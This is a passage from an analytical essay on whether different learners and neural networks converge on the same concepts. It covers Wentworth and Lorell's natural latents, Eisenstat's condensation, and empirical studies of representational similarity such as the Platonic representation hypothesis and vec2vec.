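For parts *X*₁ and *X*₂ and a latent Λ, mediation means that *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ). Redundancy means that *H*(Λ | *X*₁) and *H*(Λ | *X*₂) are both zero, where *H*(Λ | *X*) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains when we know *X*. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container comes close to meeting both conditions. We can measure it in any region, and once we know it, knowing the exact motions of the molecules in one region gives us almost no help in predicting those in another.

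In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. She starts out thinking that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely for the coin's bias, which is its probability of landing heads. If the first run contains 700 heads, her probability that the next flip will be heads rises from 50% to 701/1,002, or about 70%. But if she already knew that the bias was 0.7, the first run wouldn't change her expectations about the second, so the bias mediates between the runs.

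Redundancy holds only approximately, because 1,000 flips reveal the bias only to within about 0.03. Carol could use a coarser summary, but it would explain less of the connection between the runs. The two runs share about 3.9 bits of information in total.

| Summary | Bits of uncertainty about it after seeing one run | Bits the runs still share once we know it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the first run had more heads or more tails | 0.058 (after seeing the second run) | about 2.9 |
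| The bias to the nearest tenth | about 0.3 | about 0.9 |
| The exact bias | No finite run reveals it | 0 |

Wentworth and Lorell calculated the 0.058 figure, and the others are approximations from the same assumptions. Rounding more finely lowers the last column and raises the middle one, so the bias is only roughly a natural latent here. Interesting natural latents are usually approximate, and some collections of observations have none. An exact one exists only if every part always gives the same value for some quantity and the parts are otherwise independent.

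The definition has changed. Wentworth and Lorell's March 2025 draft required only that we could ignore any one part without losing information about the latent. A natural latent combined with the result of an unrelated coin flip would therefore still count as natural. The September 2025 version excludes this combination, because the result of the flip can't be learned from either part.

### The translation theorem

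Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different latents, each of which mediates between the parts. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof that a natural latent is enough is short in the exact case. Alice can work out her latent from either part alone, and the two results always agree. Given Bob's latent, the parts are independent, so the two results are too. Independent quantities always agree only if neither varies, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

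The redundancy condition is necessary if Alice's latent must be a function of any mediating latent Bob might use. Bob could use a copy of the first part, which mediates because someone who knows the first part can learn nothing more about it from the second. Alice's latent must then be a function of the first part alone. Bob could equally have copied the second part, so her latent must be a function of that alone as well, as the redundancy condition requires.

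When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about Alice's latent is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. In the coin example, the bias mediates perfectly, so the mediation error is 0. Either run nearly determines which side came up more often, so the redundancy error is only 0.058 bits. The theorem therefore implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about which side that was. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

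If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each is a function of the other, so they contain the same information. This is the closest the theory comes to showing that two minds must share a concept.

### Grue and scrambled temperatures

Wentworth and Lorell present their theorem as a response to Quine's point that models with very different internal structures can make the same predictions. The theorem limits how much those structures can differ, but it assumes that the models make the same predictions, which raises Goodman's puzzle again.

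Suppose Alice will see one batch of emeralds before time *t* and another that nobody examines until after *t*. She expects the batches to be the same colour, though she doesn't know which. The shared colour is then a natural latent, because either batch reveals it. This would still be true if she described the emeralds as "grue" and "bleen", since she could work out the colour from those words. Now suppose Bob expects the batches to match in being grue or bleen, so he expects green emeralds before *t* to be followed by blue ones. The theorem doesn't apply to Alice and Bob, because they make different predictions. It assumes that learners already agree about which patterns to extend, and Goodman asked what could justify that.

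The theorem also doesn't distinguish a quantity from a scrambled version of it. Let "schmemperature" be the same as temperature except that 10 degrees and 90 degrees are swapped. Each is a function of the other, so schmemperature meets both conditions as well as temperature does. Temperature would do better on Lewis's score, because schmemperature takes longer to define. We can use natural latents to identify which differences in the world a learner's concept is sensitive to, but not to rule out interpretations that permute the concept's values.

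### What counts as a part?

Critics of Wentworth's programme have objected that its definitions depend on how we divide the world into variables. Suppose that two particles are either both near +10 or both near −10, and that each is off by 1 in a random direction. We can infer which side they are on from the position of either particle, so the side is a natural latent. But physicists also describe such systems by the midpoint between the particles and the difference between their positions. The difference is −2, 0 or 2 on either side, so we can infer the side only from the midpoint, and the redundancy is lost.

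Wentworth replies that physics provides a strongly preferred division, because things mostly affect what is near them. On his view, it makes sense to treat each small region of space as a part, and it doesn't matter how we describe its contents. The critics doubt that this excludes every troublesome description, since a midpoint is a reasonable quantity that belongs to no single region. Wentworth's reply is still plausible for learners like animals and cameras, which receive information from particular places. It is less clear what the parts should be for a network trained on text.

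The choice of parts has some of the role that perfectly natural properties had for Lewis, because both theories need a starting point that the learner doesn't choose. Wentworth's theory needs much less, however. Lewis had to define dogs and shoes in the language of physics, whereas Wentworth needs only a division into regions and a set of predictions about them. The problem of Pythagorean worlds therefore doesn't arise, because if quarks turned out to consist of smaller particles, the predictions about everyday things would stay the same, and so would the natural latents of those things.

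A reader commenting on an earlier post with a similar title, *Natural latents*, worries about circularity. If we start from the view that dogs are things and then look for mathematics that fits, it's no surprise when the mathematics picks out dogs. The commenter prefers the way thermodynamics developed, where people first observed that heat moves things and only later arrived at entropy.

### From theorems to learners

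Even if the parts are clear, one latent may be a function of another and still be hard to translate into it. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original but is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it, and the theorem allows Bob's latent to be related to Alice's in this way. The theorem about alignment maps had a similar weakness, since an unrestricted map could match almost any algorithm to almost any network. Wentworth agrees that the theory needs an account of how learners encode their abstractions.

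Critics also objected that the early theorems concerned infinite distances, at which the abstractions we care about can disappear. For example, how fast a gear is turning matters to someone across the room, but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this objection, and the error bounds in the 2025 paper partly answer it.

The largest gap is between the theorems and the empirical claims. No theorem shows that our world contains many natural latents, or that training leads networks to use them. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect networks to use them. A natural latent contains no more information than any other mediator, so a system that must pass information through a narrow channel would tend to use it. It also contains everything that each part reveals redundantly, so a system that must cope with missing or faulty inputs would tend to keep track of it. These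 reasons are sensible, but only experiments can show how strong such pressures are. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on this.

*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) brings the mathematics closer to real language models. It assumes that hidden concepts generate text. It proves that if a passage almost completely determines its concepts, and the possible next words are varied enough, a trained model's internal representation is approximately a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of those concepts. The first condition resembles redundancy, except that the concepts only need to be recoverable from the whole passage, not from each part of it. But the proof assumes that the concepts exist, so it doesn't show whether they are the ones people use.

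### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of "condensation" (2025) is a rival account of when learners must share concepts. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it using an information desk whose clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks some questions, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, whatever the visitor asks. Compression instead makes the whole collection of notebooks as small as possible, even if nobody can then find anything in it.

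*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example with three words. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each word is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools, with equal chances. The three words contain four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each word. The first two words contain three of these bits.

| How we file the information | Bits fetched to answer "What are words 1 and 2?" |
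|---|---|
| Each word in its own notebook | 4, because both notebooks contain the topic |
| Topic in a notebook tagged with all three words | 3 |
| Topic in a notebook tagged only with words 2 and 3 | 4, because the notebook for word 1 must repeat the topic |

Only the middle system fetches no more than it needs for every possible question. Eisenstat proved that if two systems both achieve this, then for any set of questions, the notebooks tagged with at least those questions contain the same information in both systems. An approximate version of the result covers systems that nearly achieve it.

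The topic is also a natural latent, since any word reveals it and the words are independent once we know it. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents*, show that we can turn any natural latent into a condensation by putting it in a single notebook with all the tags. The agreement result for natural latents then follows from Eisenstat's. Condensation is more general because it can also describe information that only some of the parts share. For example, a library of photographs might have one notebook for all mammals and another for dogs.

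A perfect condensation is possible only if each observation reveals everything in the shared notebooks that bear on it, which is rare outside simple examples. Demski adds that the theory of condensation doesn't account for how much computation is needed, and that its rule for fetching notebooks seems artificial.

Eisenstat (2026), in *Research Directions in Condensation*, describes cases in which learners should agree only loosely. In a long random walk, for example, a point moves one step up or down each second. Two learners could each summarise the walk by recording the point's position at certain moments, then at moments between those, and so on, but choose different moments. Their records would not match one to one, but a few of one learner's records would largely determine each of the other's. If real concepts are like this, an interpreter might need several human concepts to express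 one of a network's concepts, and there would be no single correct label for it.

Kirchner applied the condensation score to features from small language models. With artificial data that contained seven known concepts, a sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It also did better than principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, on the opening words of children's stories. But principal component analysis did better when the shared information was which of 50 words had appeared at the start of a prompt. The autoencoder had split this information into separate features, such as one for "gym" and one for "pen", and four such features provide little information about which of the 50 words appeared.

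This is useful evidence about methods for finding features, but it doesn't test whether learners converge. Kirchner acknowledges not having tested the theory's central prediction, which is that two representations that score well will contain the same concepts. One test would be to train two autoencoders from different random seeds and compare the results.

Eisenstat regards Wentworth's theory as too objective because it suggests there is one right way to represent the world. Condensation starts from a set of questions that matter to someone, and learners who ask different questions may form different concepts. Demski notes that the mathematics doesn't fully reflect this view, since it can still imply that one set of latents is correct once the questions are fixed. In *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski (2026) calls the advantage of such a representation "local relevance", meaning that we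 can answer a typical question by looking at a small part of the information.

### A constraint and a prediction

Lewis's constraint and Wentworth's hypothesis are both reasons to prefer *dog* to bizarre alternatives. Lewis holds that naturalness is part of what makes an interpretation correct, whereas Wentworth predicts which concepts learners acquire, and that prediction could turn out to be false.

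The hypothesis is closer to what Weatherson called epistemic naturalness than to Lewis's ranking based on physics. Suppose we treat two large groups of dogs like Carol's two runs of flips. Anything we can learn about the second group from the first depends on what dogs have in common, such as their anatomy and typical behaviour, so a summary of these common features lets us generalise from one group to the other. If only one dog had ever existed, most of its details would not help us predict anything else. Wentworth's theory thus partly explains why some properties are projectable, which Williams's derivation took as given. The explanation is only partial because it starts from a set of predictions and doesn't say why they are reasonable.

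The difference between the two claims also affects how we can test the hypothesis. If we interpret every network with a preference for natural contents, we will tend to find natural concepts in all of them, and some of the apparent convergence will come from that preference. A fair test has to compare what networks do with their inputs before we decide what their internal states are about.

### If the hypothesis is true

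If learners converge on human-like summaries, charity and naturalness will seldom conflict. In the pyrite example, an interpreter had to decide how much extra complexity to accept in order to avoid three false sentences. That decision matters less if learners rarely acquire concepts like *gold, or pyrite seen in poor light*, because the natural interpretation will then usually also fit best.

A human-like reading would also be good evidence about what a network represents. Nine pictures of brown and white dogs are compatible with countless contents, but we could ignore most of those contents if networks hardly ever learn them. We would still need to test the few serious alternatives, just as a parent might check whether a child who says "dog" also uses the word for wolves.

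However, the hypothesis couldn't replace the constraint. An interpreter could accept that a direction in a network responds to dogs and still claim that each response is about another picture, as in the permutation argument. Rejecting that claim would still require something like Lewis's naturalness or Williams's good reasons.

### If it is false, or true only of some concepts

Lewis's constraint could be correct even if the hypothesis is false, though it would be harder to apply. If a network sorted pictures by hidden patterns, whether its concepts were about those patterns or about ordinary things would often depend on how much naturalness counts relative to fit, which Lewis left vague. A plain English label would be weak evidence of what a concept was about, even if it described the strongest examples well.

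In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth interprets the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as basically rejecting the hypothesis and expecting AI systems to use concepts fundamentally alien to ours, "at least in the places which matter". On this view, a network might share our concept of a tree and still think about the most important things in ways we couldn't follow. So a long list of shared concepts wouldn't settle the disagreement.

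It is also possible that powerful AI systems will converge with one another but not with us. Researchers would then first need to acquire the concepts of one system, much as physics students acquire the concept of entropy, but they could use what they learned to interpret the next.

The hypothesis may well be true of some concepts and false of others. Temperature is a strong candidate because we can measure it in any region of a gas. The number three is harder, because if a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water are on the floor, we can't tell from any one of them that there are three objects. "Three" is still as useful a concept as any, so the theory seems to need a separate account of mathematical concepts.

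Dog-like texture shows that the answer can also depend on what a learner observes. Any patch of a dog's coat reveals its texture, so texture is a good summary of what neighbouring patches of one photograph share. To connect a photograph of a shorn dog with a bark and a paw print, we need a concept more like *dog*. A network trained only on photographs might therefore learn texture while a child learns *dog*, and each would have learned a natural summary of its own observations. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that disputes the hypothesis, quotes a definition on which a wide variety of systems should converge. This case suggests that systems that work differently should converge only if they observe fairly similar things.

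If the hypothesis is only partly true, we can't rely on it as a general reason to trust human-like interpretations of a network's concepts. For each concept, we would have to check whether the network's inputs repeat the relevant information in many places and whether the network needs it for its task.

### Are human values natural abstractions?

Wentworth is more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that human values themselves are. People care about their friends, their dogs and the trees in their street, and few care about the positions of particular molecules. Friends, dogs and trees affect many parts of the world, so a learner could discover them without knowing that anyone cares about them.

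Human values are more complicated. If by Sally's values we mean whatever explains her choices, there is some reason to think they are a natural abstraction, because they show up repeatedly in what she does. Representing such values would help a system predict people over long periods. But by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, Sally's choices fit many combinations of what she wants and how well she plans. Her values may also include what she would want after more reflection, and her past choices may contain little information about that.

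Some of these concepts also depend on the people who use them. Whether a text is easy to understand, for example, depends on the reader as well as the text. An AI system that could read anything might have no use for our concept of easy reading, except to predict us. The same could be true of our concepts of the funny, the beautiful and the humiliating. Williams's argument about moral wrongness doesn't remove this difficulty, because it concerns what a community's concept refers to once its members link it to blame. It gives no reason to expect a learner that doesn't make that link to acquire the concept.

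*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that current AI systems have to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness at a very early stage. This shows that networks can acquire such concepts, but it is weak evidence that the concepts are natural, because language models learn from human writing, which already contains them. A system that learned about the world without human language would be a better test.

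A system could also have a concept of honesty without being motivated to be honest. The essay accepts this, but argues that early understanding makes human-like concepts more likely to shape a system's motives. The natural abstractions hypothesis is about which concepts a learner has, so even its strongest version would not settle what motivates the learner.

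## Do different networks learn the same concepts?

The natural abstractions hypothesis predicts that different learners will come to use the same concepts. To test this without first interpreting the networks, researchers give two networks the same inputs and compare how each network arranges those inputs.

### Measuring similarity

We can't compare two networks' activations number by number. One layer may have 500 units and another 2,000, and even layers of the same size can store the same information along different directions. But we can compare which inputs each network treats as alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two networks each give a picture a single activation:

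| Picture | Activation in network A | Activation in network B | Nearest neighbour in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 0 | 0 | Terrier |
| Terrier | 1 | 1 | Poodle |
| Van | 10 | 20 | Lorry |
| Lorry | 11 | 21 | Van |
| Daisy | 20 | 10 | Tulip |
| Tulip | 21 | 11 | Daisy |

One common measure finds each input's *k* nearest neighbours in each network and calculates the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common. If *k* is 1, the score here is 1, the maximum. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. With only one activation per input, as here, CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns, which is 0.25. The scores differ because each input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but the groups are in a different order. The vehicles are between the dogs and the flowers in A, while the flowers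 are in the middle in B.

To find the scores we would get by chance, we can shuffle B's pictures at random, so that A's poodle might be paired with B's tulip. Both measures then average 0.2, so the neighbour score is far above chance and the CKA score is hardly above it.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Among the 78 vision models they compared, those that did well on a range of other visual tasks were more alike than those that did badly.

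Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. The highest score was 0.16, which means the two models shared, on average, fewer than two of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01. They leave open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or large differences that still need explaining.

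Researchers have given three reasons to expect different networks to converge on the same representations. First, fewer representations are good enough when a network has to perform many tasks rather than a few. Second, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Third, networks favour simple solutions.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives a mathematical argument that networks trained on different kinds of data can learn the same similarities. The argument assumes an idealised world that consists of separate events. Suppose two events each occur in 10% of short periods, and both occur in 4% of them. By chance, both would occur in only 1%, so they occur together four times as often as chance predicts. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio, here 2 bits, is their pointwise mutual information. Some networks learn to tell observations that occur close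 together from observations that don't. With enough data, the similarity that such a network assigns to two observations approaches their pointwise mutual information plus a constant. If every event has one picture and one caption of its own, pictures occur together exactly as often as their captions do. A network trained on pictures and a network trained on captions will then assign the same similarities, up to a constant.

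Real pictures and captions don't match one to one. A picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph. Huh and colleagues accept that such differences may limit convergence, and they found that vision and language models agreed more when the captions were more detailed.

### Correcting for chance

Larger models may get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes two ways this happens. First, wider layers have higher CKA scores by chance. With 1,024 inputs, two layers whose activations effectively vary along 100 dimensions would score about 0.10, and two layers with 300 such dimensions would score about 0.29. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest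 score, which tends to rise with the number of comparisons. Deeper models have more layers to compare, and a model with 24 layers and one with 32 require 768 comparisons.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions many times and finding the highest score each time. They then measured how far the real score exceeded a threshold that few of the shuffled scores reached. The correction reduced CKA's correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and name this weaker hypothesis after Aristotle.

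The correction may remove too much. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the threshold depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair that produced the real score. Suppose a small model has a score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, while a large one has a score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.29. The corrected score is the excess over the threshold divided by the largest possible excess. This is 0.30/0.90 = 0.33 for the small model and 0.21/0.71 = 0.30 for the large one, so the score now falls with size instead of rising.

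Something similar happened with the LLaMA-1 language models, where the correlation between CKA and model size went from 0.68 to −0.85. But when Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, the correction didn't reverse the trend in any of the four model families they tested. Some of these families contain only three sizes, so the trends are weak evidence either way. Shi and colleagues conclude that it is still an open question whether networks converge on the overall arrangement of inputs.

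The neighbour trend is also somewhat uncertain. Huh and colleagues capped extreme activations before measuring similarity. When Shi and colleagues left out this step for another model family, BLOOMZ, the correlation between model size and shared neighbours in the middle layers fell from 0.84 to −0.92.

### Local or global agreement?

Unlike the neighbour measure, CKA covers distant inputs as well as close ones and depends on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences. For each model, it joins all the inputs with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links that appear in both models' trees. This number increased with the models' ability, even after correction for chance. When the lengths of the links also had to match, agreement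 fell and the trend became flatter. The paper concludes that models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

The six pictures show why the count of shared links is weaker evidence of global agreement than it seems. Each tree has five links, and the three that the trees share all join nearest neighbours (poodle to terrier, van to lorry, and daisy to tulip). The other two links in each tree connect the groups and carry the global information, and these differ between the trees. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of those that real vision and language models shared. In nearly all cases, the models also shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number of these shared links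 grows with model size.

The agreement may be only coarse. In a collection of about a thousand pictures, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may just be the only other picture of a car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) repeated the comparison with much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the score with ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. With so many pictures, the vision model's nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car, so the two don't match even though both are sensible.

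Some of this decline is due to the measure, since ten neighbours are a much smaller share of 15 million pictures than of 1,024. When Koepke and colleagues used the nearest 1% of the collection instead, the score stayed stable. But the decline isn't inevitable, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. Shi and colleagues found that the score for language models that differed only in their random seed hardly changed as the collection grew. The results therefore show that vision and language models agree on broad categories and disagree on finer distinctions.

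Details missing from captions explain only part of the gap between vision and language models. If a theory based on natural latents is right, we would expect the models to agree only on what both the picture and the caption reveal, and a short caption may reveal the category "car" but not the pose. Koepke and colleagues tested this with captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions increased agreement, but the improvement stopped at between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that ranks the distances between all pairs of inputs, agreement between vision and language models remained at 51–58% of the agreement between vision models. The two kinds of model therefore also seem to organise the same details differently.

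They also found that recent language models haven't continued the original trend. Models that are better at reasoning and general knowledge no longer agree more with the vision models, although models that are better at predicting text still agree somewhat more.

### Translating without a dictionary

The best evidence for detailed agreement comes from models of the same kind. A text embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers, or vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. We usually can't compare vectors from different models directly. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a system called vec2vec to translate one model's vectors into another's, without giving it vectors from both models for the same passage.

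They gave it vectors for a million passages from one model and vectors for a million different passages from the other. It learned to translate vectors in both directions under three main requirements:

- A translated vector must be hard to distinguish from a real vector of the target model.
- Translating a vector there and back must recover the original.
- Translation must preserve how similar vectors are to one another.

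They tested the system on new passages by checking whether each translation was closer to the right vector than to any of the 8,191 others in the test batch. Between 82% and 100% of translations were, depending on the models. Success in translating among three of the five models is less impressive, because their vectors were already so similar that nearly all passages matched without translation. For the other combinations, accuracy without translation was about 0%, so the system must have found a real correspondence.

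The task would be impossible if the arrangement of vectors were too symmetrical. In network A's column, for example, the distances stay the same if we swap the poodle with the tulip, the terrier with the daisy, and the van with the lorry. Someone who saw only unlabelled points couldn't tell the dogs from the flowers, just as we can't tell *i* from −*i* using the truths of arithmetic alone. The success of vec2vec shows that the arrangement of real text vectors is asymmetrical enough to rule out most such swaps.

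However, all these models learned from human text, and the translator's training passages came from one collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. On medical records, which differ from that collection, accuracy ranged from 100% for some pairs of models to 1% for another. Jha and colleagues also limit their hypothesis to networks with the same kind of input and training objective. They claim closer agreement between networks than Huh and colleagues do, but for far fewer networks.

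We could also compare individual concepts instead of whole arrangements. Huh and colleagues cite work on "Rosetta neurons", units in different vision models that respond to the same patterns. For language models, such comparisons often rely on sparse autoencoders, which can learn different features from the same model when trained with different random seeds.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared concepts in four language models. Agreement was higher between models with similar architectures, and architecture predicted agreement better than the organisation that trained the model or the source of its data. In three of the four models, concepts on the same topic clustered together, as "doctor" and "hospital" might. But synonyms, such as "doctor" and "physician", clustered reliably in only one model. If the models were converging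 on meanings, we would expect synonyms to cluster at least as reliably as words on the same topic. The paper suggests that the agreement mostly reflects which words often occur together in the training texts.

### A shared world or shared records?

This suggests a rival to the Platonic hypothesis, which is that networks may agree because they learn from the same human records, not because they discover the structure of the world. People photograph things that interest them, usually in daylight and from a few metres away, and write captions about what they think worth mentioning. Even a collection that includes satellite images and medical scans depends on which instruments people have built and what they have chosen to examine.

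Experiments confirm that shared data and shared tasks make networks more alike. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small networks and varied how much training data each pair shared. More overlap generally led to higher CKA scores. They then kept the data the same and varied the task, using pictures that each had a shape, a digit and a colour. Pairs in which one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit had lower scores than pairs in which both learned to name all three.

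The second result may partly be due to chance similarity. The networks that named one attribute had to distinguish 8 or 10 classes, while those that named all three had to distinguish 800 and may therefore have used more dimensions. Using more dimensions raises the CKA that two networks would have by chance. The experiments also don't separate the effect of the world from the effect of how it was recorded. Even networks that had no training pictures in common were trained on pictures from the same collection, which the same people had selected in the same way.

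Architecture also contributes to similarity scores. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA score of 0.864 for language models with random weights and 0.612 for trained ones, so training apparently made the models less alike. Shuffling the inputs wouldn't reveal this problem, because it destroys every connection between the two networks' responses, including any that exist before training. Two untrained networks that both give similar activations to similar sentences will score far above the shuffled baseline without having learned anything. Studies of convergence should therefore use untrained networks as a baseline too.

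Networks that behave alike can still differ internally. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) found that small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits could reach the same accuracy while their activations still reflected differences in their earlier training. The paper presents this as proof that it can happen, and doesn't claim that it happens in large networks.

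To separate the two explanations, we would have to vary the world and the records independently. A simulated world would make this possible. We could train some networks on pictures of the kind people take, such as whole animals in daylight, and others on pictures from cameras at random places, distances and times. We could then change the world so that, for example, an animal's coat no longer went with its body shape, and take pictures of it in the way people would. After training, we would show all the networks the same test pictures and compare three kinds of pair:

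| World | Way of choosing pictures | If agreement comes from the world | If agreement comes from the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | High | High |
| Same | Different | High | Low |
| Different | Same | Low | High |

Networks with different architectures would need to show the same pattern, with higher scores than untrained networks. The outcome might well be mixed, because human records contain information about the world. A network that learns from photographs that dogs have four legs has learned something true about dogs, even though people chose the photographs.

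### What AlphaZero could teach grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. If learners converged on the same concepts only because they learned from the same human records, we would expect AlphaZero to have some concepts that people lack.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero. To test whether people could learn these concepts, they showed four top grandmasters positions typical of each one. All four improved at solving such positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may know things about chess that people don't yet know but could learn.

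This is evidence against the strongest form of the natural abstractions hypothesis, that capable learners already use the same concepts, because people had studied chess for centuries and the rules are the same for everyone. But it fits a weaker form, that different learners can come to use the same concepts once they encounter suitable examples. The sample was only four players, who were among the best in the world, so we can't infer that other people could learn these concepts or that people could learn every concept a machine has.

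It is also hard to tell whether the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concept or a different one that works equally well on the examples. Suppose that giving up a pawn to gain space on one side of the board works in every position. One player might learn to look for space and another for badly placed enemy pieces. If every example has both features, both players will improve. We would have to test them on positions with only one of these features, just as pictures of shorn dogs and furry rugs help distinguish *dog* from *dog-like texture*.

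John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, who also worked on the AlphaZero study, proposed in 2025 coining new words for machine concepts. This would avoid the usual labels' bias towards existing English words.

A new word still needs a meaning. Suppose we coin "dorn" for the content of the dog direction in our image classifier. If we define a dorn as whatever activates the direction, a picture of a cat that an attacker has altered to activate it is a picture of a dorn, and the network can never be wrong about dorns. If we teach the word with examples instead, they may fit *dog*, *dog-like texture* and the hidden pattern equally well.

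People who learn "dorn" from examples will also generalise with it. On Williams's theory, this favours interpreting their concept as standing for a property they have reason to project, such as being a dog. The network may not use its concept to generalise in this way, so the word could end up meaning something different from the network's concept it was supposed to name. To check this, we would have to see whether people and the network still agree on unusual cases.

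### Similar geometry, different content

Even perfect agreement between two networks wouldn't settle what their states represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose dogs normally cause a state, but a horse in poor light sometimes does too. An interpreter could avoid attributing a mistake by taking the content to be *dog or horse in poor light*, just as one could take "gold" to mean *gold or pyrite*.

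A second network wouldn't help if it responded to the same horses. Shared mistakes make two networks more similar, so we can't use a high similarity score to identify which responses are mistakes. This happens with the hidden patterns in adversarial examples, where networks trained in the same way often respond to the same alterations.

The score also depends on which inputs we test. A classifier that has learned *dog* and one that has learned *dog-like texture* may give every ordinary photograph the same neighbours, so their score could be perfect no matter how many such photographs we use.

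No choice of inputs rules out the permuted interpretations. The mathematical argument for the Platonic hypothesis depends only on how often events occur together, so permuting what both networks' states represent would leave every similarity unchanged. Huh and colleagues allow that an "event" could be any variable that labels observations, with no further physical meaning. So their argument could show that two networks share a structure without showing what that structure represents.

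*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but denies that this shows a single underlying reality. It objects that Huh and colleagues use "reality" to mean a probability distribution over events, and that representations can't converge on a distribution because it isn't a representation. This objection seems too quick, because Huh and colleagues do describe a representation that networks in their idealised world could converge on, one whose similarities equal the pointwise mutual information between events. The problem is that this representation doesn't determine the content either.

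Landau and Keren recommend looking at what a state does for the network. On the theories they favour, a state's content depends on its function, including how later parts of the system use it and how that use contributes to success at a task. Functions can come from learning as well as evolution. For the dog direction, we would ask which later layers use it and which responses to it were rewarded during training.

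This would exclude many accidental correlations, including those involving states that the network never uses. It might also explain why a response to a horse in poor light is a mistake, if training would have penalised it. But if dogs and dog-like texture always occurred together in training, responses to each were rewarded equally often. Two networks with the same training history could then have the same geometry and functions, and an interpreter would still need a reason to say that they represent dogs rather than dog-like texture, or the reverse.
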